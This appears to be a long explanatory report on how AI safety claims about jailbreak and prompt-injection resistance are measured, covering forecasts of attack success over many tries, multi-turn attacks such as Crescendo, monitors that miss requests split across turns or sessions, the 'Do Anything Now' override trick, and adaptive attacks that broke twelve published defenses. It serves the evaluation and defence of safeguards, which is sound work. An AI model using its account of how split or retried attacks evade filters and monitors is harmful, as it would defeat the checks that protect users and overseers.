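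> forecast ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

Suppose an attack has broken 75% of the requests after 100 tries, and α is 0.37. Going from 100 tries to 1,000 multiplies the unbroken share by (100 / 1,000)^0.37, or about 0.43. That share falls from 25% to about 11%, so the forecast for ASR@1000 is about 89%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 tries at each of the 159 HarmBench requests to establish the true curves, then gave SABER only 100 tries per request. Its forecasts of ASR@1000 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent tries, was off by 12.04 points. It fails because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, scored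 by HarmBench's own judge, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%. SABER forecast 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%.

SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, once by 6 points. The paper acknowledges this bias, which makes a system look safer than it is. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in only nine of the combinations. In the other three, requests that almost always or almost never worked tended to be more common than the distribution predicted.

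The study shows that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries, N. On a single try against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained program that adds text to the end of the prompt beat random text changes, with success rates of roughly 27% and 15%, estimated from the fitted parameters. By the 15th try the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained program. A vendor that tests each attack only once could therefore misjudge which is the worst case and focus on defending against the wrong one.

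SABER's basic formula implies that every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues also offer a version in which some share of requests can never be broken, so the success rate levels off below 100%. It is hard to tell from a small test which version applies. A request with a 0.01% chance of breaking on each try has a 99% chance of surviving 100 tries, and it would then look the same as an unbreakable one.

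Biroli compared a five-parameter model with the Beta method on two Qwen models, fitting both to at most 100 altered prompts per request and forecasting as far as 10,000. The five-parameter model's forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta method's were off by 1.7 on one Qwen model and nearly 2 on the other. In a sample checked by people, only 14% of the responses flagged by the main judge were harmful, which would undermine the absolute success rates. But the five-parameter model also forecast better with a stricter judge, and the Beta method still did better than a plain power law.

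Microsoft has released SABER as a free Python package that needs only the number of tries and successes for each request. An outside tester could use it with a modest number of tries. With about 800 in total, Feng and colleagues got a smaller error from 10 tries on each of 80 requests than from 5 on all 159 or 20 on 40. They tested SABER only on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, so its accuracy on strongly guarded products, where successes are much rarer, is unknown.

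### Where the forecasts break down

All these forecasts assume that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attacks on a product can break these assumptions in several ways.

If an attacker sends the same text to a filter that always gives the same verdict, 1,000 tries achieve no more than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* points out that tries differ only if there is randomness in the prompt, the model or the defense. When Hughes and colleagues turned off most of the randomness in the models' answers and repeated unaltered requests, even 500 tries gained them very little. A report of ASR@N should therefore state what changed between tries. The forecast can also be too low, since an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the thousandth try than on the first.

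Account bans limit the number of tries. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before the ban is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 9%, compared with 63% for someone who gets 1,000 tries without any risk of a ban. In this example, an attacker's overall chance depends mostly on how many accounts they can open. With ten accounts, it rises to about 61%, provided the company doesn't connect them.

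An attacker might mix harmful requests with harmless ones to avoid a ban. An extension of SABER for mixed traffic counts only the harmful messages toward N. If one message in ten is harmful, 1,000 messages give the attacker only about 100 tries.

Rate limits slow attackers and give the vendor time to respond. At 100 tries a day, 10,000 tries take 100 days. Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's classifiers twice in less time than that, and the second change made the biology classifier block less. A forecast of the attacker's success rate made in the first week could therefore have been too high or too low.

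The forecast also applies only to the kind of requests in the test. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β are specific to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. A curve measured on HarmBench can't be used to predict how well a biology classifier will resist repeated attempts.

### What vendors publish

Anthropic's system cards give success rates by number of attempts for prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the indirect form of this attack, in which someone hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, such as an email, a document or a code repository. The attacker is a third party and the user is the victim, so banning the user's account wouldn't stop the attacker. The attacker can plant the same instructions in many places, but may never see how the agent responded, which makes it harder to learn from failures.

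The table compares the published figures with what the formula for independent tries would give if every scenario were equally difficult.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | If all scenarios were equally difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same test | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | nearly 100% |
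| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. More than a third of the scenarios survived 100 attempts. Almost all of them would have been broken if every attempt had succeeded at the average rate, so some scenarios were much harder to break than others. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the test, found attack success rates as high as 92% for competing models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

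The kind of work the agent does can matter more than the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If a company quoted only the coding result, its claim would be true but wouldn't cover the products many of its customers use.

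A different attacker can also change the result. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attack tool succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment without safeguards, and on 2.09% with them. The attacks differed from those used on Opus 4.6, so these figures don't show that Opus 4.8 was weaker.

The figures for Opus 5, released in July 2026, look much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. According to TechFeed, the newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. It replaced an older benchmark that Claude models had nearly saturated, so the Opus 5 curve can't be compared directly with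 the one for Opus 4.5. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the external prompt injection benchmark.

An attacker who can automate attempts can easily make more than 15. If the attempts are independent, each one adds no more to ASR@N than the one before it, so the rate at 15 attempts limits how high ASR@N can go with more attempts. For Opus 5 on this benchmark, ASR@100 must be at least 2%, the rate at 15 attempts, and at most 100/15 times that rate, or about 13%. An attacker who adapts could exceed that upper limit.

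Readers should also check whether a figure with "Best-of-N" in its label is an ASR@N. Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, against what it called a "Best-of-N" attacker, which combined many known techniques. With Opus 4.5, improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. But Anthropic's chart gives a single rate for each setup and doesn't show how success grew with the number of tries.

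Other vendors have published less of this. In early 2026, VentureBeat reported that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 gave no success rates by number of attempts. OpenAI's later card for Astra comes closer, since its multi-turn score requires the model to withstand all n attacks on a request. But a score at one value of n doesn't show how fast resistance falls as attempts increase. Outsiders could calculate this if vendors published the number of attempts and successes for each request.

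## Attacks spread over a conversation

The forecasts for repeated attempts assume that each attempt starts afresh. In a conversation, the model's earlier answers stay in view, and the attacker can build on them. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described the best-known attack of this kind, Crescendo, in 2024. The attacker opens with harmless questions and moves toward the harmful one in small steps. The same year, researchers at the data company Scale AI collected 537 jailbreaks that people had carried out over 2 to 34 turns. According to *M2S* (2025), a paper on condensing such conversations into single prompts, human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, against defenses that had held automated single-turn attacks to success rates below 10%. Both the attacker and the number of turns differed in that comparison, so it can't separate their effects.

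### Why a one-message filter misses them

A filter that scores one message at a time can only block what looks dangerous by itself. If someone splits a harmful request into seven questions that a student might ask, the filter passes all seven. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation and define it by three conditions:

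- The conversation as a whole breaks the policy.
- The risk score of every single turn stays below the filter's threshold.
- A score that takes the earlier turns into account does cross its own threshold.

The last condition limits the term to attacks that a better filter could catch. If the whole conversation looks exactly like a student's homework, a filter can't detect the attack even by reading all of it.

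*AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, measured how much more a filter catches as it sees more of a task. The best of four open filters, Llama-Guard-3-8B, flagged 4% of the tasks from the first step alone, 22% from the first three steps and 27% from all of them. So extra context helped a lot, and the filter still missed nearly three-quarters of the tasks. (It saw only the instructions, not what the agent did with them.)

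*DeepContext* (2026) found a wider gap in chat. A detector that keeps a running memory of the conversation caught 83% of multi-turn attacks, while Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 11%. According to the paper, Prompt Shield's figure is low because such services tend to judge each prompt in isolation. The detector's developers ran this test, so the 83% may be too high.

### What changes when the filter reads everything

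Reading the whole conversation can change how both questions and answers are judged. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), which sets out rules for labeling harmful conversations, applies every label to the full exchange because a reply that looks harmless alone can be harmful given what came before it.

Anthropic has tested this idea on its own classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared an older system, which checked the user's input and the model's output separately, with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Red-teamers looked for attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against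 the new one, which cost about 50% more to run. The rate per query fell by about half, but there were very few successful attacks to compare. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the new one would still have had two or fewer of the 15 successful attacks about a quarter of the time.

A monitor can also keep a running total without rereading anything. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a standard rule of this kind. Each turn gets a score, positive if it looks more like an attack than like ordinary use and negative if it doesn't, and the monitor halts the conversation once the total crosses a threshold:

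> total after this turn = max(0, previous total + score of this turn)

On six open-weight models, the monitor failed to flag 87.9% of successful jailbreaks. It adds up scores for each turn, so the total grows only when single turns look suspicious, and in a well-split attack none of them do. Pratap and colleagues chose this rule themselves because the published monitor they were auditing doesn't specify one, so their result is evidence against adding up turn scores, not against every monitor that tracks earlier turns.

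Filters that read the full transcript can do far better on some tests. Mishra and colleagues measured them by AUROC, the chance that a filter rates a random harmful conversation as more harmful than a random harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both scored close to 1 on conversations generated by a program. On attacks written by people, Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997, but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. A vendor that tests its filter only on generated conversations could miss such a drop.

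Mishra and colleagues also found a flaw in CoSafe, a widely used set of test conversations. In the version they examined, every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so a program that only counted turns would get a perfect score.

A monitor has to recognize an attack in time to stop it. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and marked a window in each harmful one, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent while its work is still harmless, and a flag at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

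The monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished split-up attacks from harmless work well (AUROC 0.95), but all 17 monitor setups were poor at raising their first flag inside the window. A vendor that reports only the share of harmful conversations flagged may therefore be counting flags raised after the damage.

An attacker can also split a request across separate chats, so that a filter limited to one conversation has access to only part of it. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) tests a defense that retrieves related questions from earlier sessions and has a classifier judge them together. The tradeoff with false refusals remains, since the largest classifier raised fewer false alarms than the smaller ones but missed more harmful requests.

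### Whether longer conversations succeed more often

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison by number of turns. The researchers built 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns, in which the attacker sends the same messages whatever the model replies. They compared these scripts with single-turn prompts for the same goals. Longer scripts had a larger advantage. In the five categories of harm where single-turn prompts did worst, six-turn scripts succeeded up to 44.8 percentage points more often.

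That figure overstates how much the extra turns contributed. A different program wrote the single-turn prompts, and the team had kept many of the multi-turn scripts because they worked on other models. Choosing the categories where single-turn prompts did worst also tends to exaggerate the gap.

A smaller test in the same paper is fairer. Song and colleagues took 50 new goals from an existing set of single-turn prompts and used their trained attack generators to turn them into conversations, without first selecting the conversations that worked.

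| Target model | One turn | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-turn attacks on all three models, but only by 3 to 13 percentage points, and using more than six turns did not consistently raise the success rate. The gaps are also uncertain because there were only 50 goals, so a single-turn success rate of 8% means four successes. Part of the gap may also come from better writing, since trained generators wrote the conversations but not the single-turn prompts. The choice of judge matters more. On the DeepSeek model, one judge counted 83% of the full benchmark's attacks as successes and another counted 27%.

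In Owiredu-Ashley's *ADVERSA* study, an attacking model held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each, responding to the target's replies. It succeeded in 3 of the 15 first rounds, before any pressure could build up. Its only success in the roughly 100 later rounds came in the second round of a conversation, when GPT-5.2 complied with a reworded version of a request it had just refused.

The attacks succeeded less often in later rounds, as the models mostly settled into refusing. If persistence wore the guardrails down, success should have become more common. Some of the drop is due to selection, because a conversation ended as soon as the attack worked, leaving the harder combinations of goal and model for later rounds. Each combination was also tested in only one conversation, which is far too few to compare the three models.

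The attacker was probably worse at long conversations than a person would be. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single-turn examples, and in early trials of 30 turns it dropped its goal after about 15 and started politely thanking the target. On three occasions, all against Gemini 3.1 Pro, it refused to attack, and each refusal used up a round.

The paper reports this loss as 3 of Gemini's 10 possible turns, but its table shows that Gemini's five conversations totaled about 41 rounds, so the refusals made Gemini look only slightly more resistant than it was. The effect could be much larger with an off-the-shelf model as the attacker. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, and a careless tester would have recorded those refusals as resistance by the target.

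### Extra danger or extra tries

*AutoAdv* (2025) tested an automated attack that succeeded on 86% of requests over five turns and 35% in a single turn. The paper suggests that long exchanges themselves erode a model's defenses. In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025), Yang and colleagues argue instead that multi-turn attacks mostly amount to extra tries.

AutoAdv's figures can't show whether spreading an attack over a conversation works better than retrying it, because they compare five messages (86% success) with one (35%). If every request had a 35% chance of succeeding on each independent try, 1 − 0.65^5, or 88%, would succeed within five tries. Because requests differ in difficulty, the true figure for five tries could be anywhere between 35% and 88%. The reported 86% is near the top of that range, so retries alone could explain it only if all requests were almost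 equally hard.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, examined how much of an attack's success comes from searching. They ran five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench requests. In one setting, each attack could send the target up to 50 messages and restart as its designers intended. In the other, it got at most ten messages, three retries per turn and no restarts. They also rescored the results, counting a success only if three different judges agreed. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5.

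| Attack | Own judge, up to 50 messages | Own judge, up to 10 | Three judges, up to 50 | Three judges, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack looked more than three times as effective as Crescendo when it was scored by its own judge and given the large budget, but Crescendo was ahead when attacks were limited to ten messages and scored by three judges. Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker all depended heavily on being able to go back and try another route, which suggests that much of their success comes from retrying. Crescendo did no worse with the smaller budget, so any gains it makes come within ten messages.

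Zhang and colleagues also ran Crescendo's prompt writer repeatedly with a single fixed strategy, relying on randomness for variety. After enough runs, it did about as well as X-Teaming's prompt writer, which followed a different planned strategy each time. That again looks like the effect of more tries. But all five attacks in the experiment use several turns, so it can't show how much using several turns helps compared with using one.

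A decisive test would give one attacker model the same goals, the same judge and the same number of messages, N, in three conditions:

- one conversation of N turns;
- N separate chats of one message each, with the attacker reading every earlier reply before writing the next message;
- N separate chats of one message each, with no feedback.

The gap between the first two conditions would show how much the target's memory of the conversation adds to the attack's success, and the gap between the last two would show how much the attacker gains by learning from refusals. If the first two conditions gave equal results, the turns would be little more than extra tries. In every condition, the judge should read all N replies together, since an attacker may collect useful pieces from several replies, none of which would count as a success alone.

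*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes fairly close to this design. Its multi-turn attacks get one conversation of at most five turns, and PAIR, which keeps rewriting a single prompt, gets five calls to a target that can't see the earlier ones. But the attacks still differ in how they write their prompts, and Zhang and colleagues found that this difference accounts for most of the variation in success.

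The evidence so far suggests that extra tries explain a good part of the multi-turn advantage, but nobody has run the full comparison needed to show whether they explain all of it. Even ADVERSA's one second-round success is ambiguous, because the study didn't test the successful wording in a fresh chat.

### Any reply or only the last

A conversation of ten turns produces ten replies, and the tester has to decide which of them count. Under any-turn scoring, the attack succeeds if a judge rates any reply as harmful. Under final-turn scoring, only the last reply counts. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), from the same team as SABER, scored a range of attacks both ways on the HarmBench requests. The figures below are averages over five target models.

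| Attack | When it stops | Any of the first ten replies | Final reply only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | at the end of a seven-message script | 84% | 67% |
| GOAT | when its turn budget runs out | 63% | 18% |
| X-Teaming | when a judge model reports success, or the budget runs out | 60% | 52% |
| Crescendo | when a judge model reports success, or the budget runs out | 48% | 43% |

GOAT beats Crescendo by 15 points when a success at any turn counts, but loses to it by 25 when only the final turn counts. GOAT doesn't detect when the model has complied, so it continues the attack and often ends on a refusal. Feng and colleagues also calculated the share of successes that final-turn scoring misses, using two sets of requests and two judges. The share ranged from 11% to 31% for SEMA, from 6% to 11% for Crescendo, and from 27% to 38% for Foot-in-the-Door, which also follows its plan to the end.

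Final-turn scoring is the wrong basis for a vendor's claim about resistance. As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, the attacker keeps a harmful answer from turn four even if the model refuses at turn five. A vendor that scored only the last reply could therefore report much better resistance without blocking any more harmful answers. Feng and colleagues prefer final-turn scoring for comparing attacks because any-turn scoring over N turns gives the attacker N chances. They argue that any-turn results should instead be compared with a single-turn attack's ASR@N, which is a good reason to give both attacks the same number of attempts.

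Ending an attack when a judge declares it successful introduces errors, because the judge may not give the same verdict twice. When Feng and colleagues sent the same replies back to the judge that had ended a Crescendo attack, it confirmed its verdict only 83% of the time. X-Teaming's judge confirmed its verdict 92% of the time. A different judge should therefore score the result.

### What a multi-turn result should report

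Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that testers fix the attempt budget before they start. For a conversation, a single number isn't enough to describe that budget. A report should give:

- The maximum number of turns, and how many the attacker typically used.
- Resets: whether the attacker could delete a refused message, go back to an earlier turn or open a new conversation. Chain of Attack deletes turns as it goes, so its final transcripts look shorter than the attacks were.
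- The stopping rule, including who or what decided that the attack had succeeded, and whether the score covers any reply or only the last.
- The feedback the attacker saw, which might be the replies alone, a judge's scores or the name of the guardrail that blocked a message.
- The total number of messages that reached the target, counting abandoned conversations and leaving out rounds in which the attacker itself refused.

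The entry can be short. For ADVERSA, it would read: "There was one conversation per goal and model, with at most ten rounds and no restarts. Each conversation stopped at the first success or after two attacker refusals in a row. The attacker saw replies but no scores. About 112 messages were sent."

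## Fixed attack lists and attackers who adapt

The scripted conversations in *MultiBreak* are static attacks, which the tester fixes in advance. ADVERSA's attacker responded to the target's replies, so its attacks were adaptive. Single-prompt attacks can also be static or adaptive. A tester can run through a list of known jailbreaks once, or let someone see which ones fail and rework them until one succeeds.

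A fixed list answers some questions well. If a vendor runs the same list before and after an update and more attacks succeed the second time, the update has probably weakened the guardrails. If a jailbreak that has circulated for years still works on a model, anyone can copy it and use it. Because every model faces the same attacks, a large gap in attack success rates between two models shows which one resists those attacks better.

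Passing a test built on a fixed list of attacks is much weaker evidence about a guardrail than failing one. Attackers don't have to stick to the list, and if the list is public, vendors have had more time to block those attacks than any others.

### Holistic AI's perfect score

In February 2025, days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the London company Holistic AI tested it with 37 jailbreak prompts that used known tricks such as "Do Anything Now", which tells the model to ignore its rules. An automated classifier and human reviewers graded the answers. Claude blocked all 37 prompts and gave safe answers to 200 others. Holistic AI, which sells AI auditing software, called this "flawless adversarial resistance" and told businesses they could deploy the model "with confidence". *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (Lazzaro, 2025), published in Fortune, reported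 the result under a headline that credited it to an independent audit.

Holistic AI gave the same test to other models. The GPT-4.5 figures come from Holistic AI's *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library*.

| Model | Jailbreak prompts blocked | Safe answers to all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 of 37 | 237 of 237 |
| OpenAI o1 | 37 of 37 | 232 of 237 |
| GPT-4.5 | 36 of 37 | 236 of 237 |
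| DeepSeek R1 | 12 of 37 | 210 of 237 |
| Grok-3 | 1 of 37 | not available |

Most of the well-known jailbreaks in the test worked against DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3, and the gap between them and the other three models is far too large to be chance. But Claude resisted only one more jailbreak prompt than GPT-4.5, and no more than o1.

Claude did better than o1 only on the other 200 prompts, which had little to do with jailbreaks. In the GPT-4.5 test, these were 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones on similar topics, according to Axios' *Threat spotlight* (2025). Lazzaro writes that "unsafe" answers included pseudoscientific health advice and risky investment tips. The Fortune article also gives R1's unsafe rate on these 200 prompts as 11%, but that figure includes the jailbreak prompts. Without them, R1 gave 2 unsafe answers out of 200 and o1 gave 5.

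If the 37 prompts were a random sample from a larger collection of jailbreaks, a perfect score would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 7.8%. A model that failed on 5% of the collection would have a 15% chance of a perfect score, yet someone who tried 20 jailbreaks from the collection on it would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Holistic AI would have needed about 300 prompts with no failures to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

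Even that limit would apply only to jailbreaks like the ones on the list. In April 2025, *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model with an automated attacker that plans a conversation and rewrites its messages when the target becomes less cooperative. At its most generous settings, with up to 50 plans per request and ten turns per conversation, the attack succeeded on 96.2% of HarmBench requests, compared with 67.9% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same settings. The model with the perfect score was therefore easier to break than its predecessor.

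X-Teaming's 96.2% success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably too high. GPT-4o judged the answers, and requiring three judges to agree cut X-Teaming's success rate by a third in Zhang and colleagues' test on GPT-5. But a cut of that size would still leave the rate above 60%, which is hard to reconcile with "flawless".

### AILuminate and the resilience gap

A much larger fixed test comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit industry consortium that develops benchmarks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, which came out in October 2025. The test starts with 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of harm, such as violent crime and privacy violations. Each system first answers the plain prompts, and a judge model labels every answer as violating or not. A program then rewrites each prompt using every jailbreak technique on a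 fixed list, and the same judge labels the new answers. The headline measure is the difference:

> resilience gap = safe rate on plain prompts − safe rate under attack

Measuring the safe rate both with and without attacks helps distinguish models that were already unsafe from models that the attacks made unsafe. The gap between the two rates isn't enough by itself, because a model that answers every harmful request has a gap of zero. Sexual content had the smallest gap of any category, 6.4 percentage points, but also the lowest safe rate before any attack, 59.3%.

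Across 39 text systems, the average safe rate fell 19.8 points under attack, from 79.9% to 60.1%. MLCommons also grades each system from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparing its rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference system. Under attack, 35 of the 39 got a lower grade, six of them by two levels, and none did better than Good. The drop was 25.3 points for five systems that also accept images, though they faced only two attack techniques.

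The techniques' effects varied widely around the average. Two sharply reduced safety, while the weakest had almost no effect overall. Every technique except the weakest lowered at least one system's safe rate by more than 30 points. The benchmark gives every technique equal weight, so adding weak ones to the list shrinks the gap without making any system safer. A persistent attacker would drop the techniques that didn't work, so a system's worst result on any technique is a better guide to its resistance to that attacker than its average.

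The judge is a more serious problem. On a labeled sample of answers to attack prompts, it wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe answers and missed 17.1% of the harmful ones. It flagged 39.9% of answers under attack, and the Rogan–Gladen correction for these errors puts the harmful share at about 19%. On the plain prompts it flagged 20.1%, and the correction gives a negative number, because a judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of safe answers would flag more than 20.1% even if every answer were safe. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower on the plain prompts than on the labeled sample. If attack prompts cause errors in the judge as well as the model, some of the 19.8-point gap comes from the judge.

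Buyers can't use these results to choose a product. MLCommons tested only models with downloadable weights and doesn't name them on its results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. Goel and colleagues presented the release as a draft meant to show that the method works, and planned to publish a full version 1.0 in early 2026.

Version 0.7 came out in February 2026 without scores, and MLCommons (2026) announced it with the words "This is not a Benchmark release". The accompanying paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), explains that comparative results could have misled readers because the team hadn't measured the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack. Withholding the scores was the right decision, given the error rates in version 0.5.

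Version 0.7 instead sets out a classification of attacks. It sorts single prompts by how they manipulate the model, into four families:

- small changes of wording or spelling;
- encodings and unusual formats;
- open attempts to override the rules, including role-play;
- requests assembled or ordered in misleading ways.

The classification puts each attack in exactly one category and leaves out multi-turn attacks. Maple and colleagues argue that informal collections contain too many famous role-play prompts, so a model can look robust because it has learned to refuse those. Without fixed categories, it is also unclear whether a better score reflects a better model or an easier list. In June 2026, MLCommons' benchmark page still described the anonymous test of open-weight models.

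### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence of how far static results can mislead. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses with methods adapted to each one. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. On a benchmark's static attacks, the rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. The table gives the results under adaptive attack.

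| Defense | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
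| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Three separate filters that screen text | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filter that screens text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Repeats the task with a hidden prompt and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

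Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so an unreliable judge can't explain the difference. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defenses in an online competition, and together they broke every scenario.

These results don't carry over directly to a company's claim that its chatbot resists jailbreaks. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks, while the other ten defenses were tested against prompt injection. Most of the 12 are research prototypes or freely available filters, although Model Armor is a Google product. The attackers also didn't face account bans, and their attacks on the filters used each filter's confidence score, which customers of a chatbot rarely see.

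The adaptive attackers also had more tries. Against RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model that got 32 sessions of five attempts at each target. If a defense failed independently on 1% of attempts, 160 attempts would break it 80% of the time even without adaptation. The study doesn't separate the gains from learning from the gains from persistence. A product that resists persistent manipulation has to withstand both, so the distinction matters more for designing defenses than for judging a vendor's claim.

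MELON's two results show that secrecy helped a little. Its designers assumed that attackers wouldn't know about the hidden prompt. Learning the design raised an attacker's success rate to 95%, but an attacker without that knowledge still succeeded 76% of the time, so most of the weakness didn't depend on knowing the design.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A defense that takes a skilled team a month to break could have the same 95% attack success rate in their table as one that takes an afternoon.

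### Why testers still use fixed lists

Adaptive testing is expensive. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known automated attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce one short string of text. People are often better attackers than programs, but they cost more and vary in skill.

The results are also hard to repeat and compare. An attacker that learns from its target tries a different sequence of attacks each time, and a human team that has broken a system once can't test it again without knowing what worked. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defense and mostly followed the test procedure from that defense's original paper. They warn that the numbers may not be comparable, so PIGuard's 71% attack success rate doesn't prove that it is better than MetaSecAlign, at 96%.

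Maple and colleagues see these as good reasons to want a standard test. A company that has to justify its safeguards to an auditor needs a result that someone else can reproduce, and one-off red-teaming exercises rarely provide one. FAR.AI also tested four leading models under identical conditions for the ranking it announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

The two positions are compatible if a fixed list serves only as a minimum standard. Suppose 20% of the attacks on a public list work against a product. Anyone can copy those attacks, so the product is at least that vulnerable on the requests in the test, apart from errors by the judge. If none of the listed attacks work, the vendor has met the minimum, but the result puts no upper limit on an adaptive attacker's success rate. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about adaptive tests. They say no experiment can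 prove a defense robust, and the best evidence one can provide is that a serious attempt to break the defense failed.

Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, argues that single-turn benchmarks such as HarmBench and AILuminate understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. It also recommends that vendors publish success rates for each family of attacks with every new model, and make deployment depend on whether resistance to the top three attack procedures has got worse. A fixed list is well suited to checking for such a decline.

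Testers can also make adaptive testing more repeatable by fixing the attacker instead of the prompts. They would run the same attacking program against every product, with the same goals, number of messages and judge, and let it write its own prompts. Rahman and colleagues released X-Teaming's code, so outsiders could run such a comparison. The prompts would differ between runs, so testers would need several runs per product to see how much the success rate varied by chance.

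### Patching to the test

A fixed attack list loses value once vendors can train on it. A vendor might add the published prompts to its refusal training, or write a filter that recognizes their wording. The score then improves even if the underlying weakness remains, and a small rewording could make the attack work again. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident, since published jailbreaks spread online and may end up in training data.

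RPO's developers optimized its protective text against previously generated jailbreaks and other automated attacks, and the defense failed against 98% of adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Training on known attacks is a sensible way to block them, but testing on those same attacks can't show whether the defense also blocks others.

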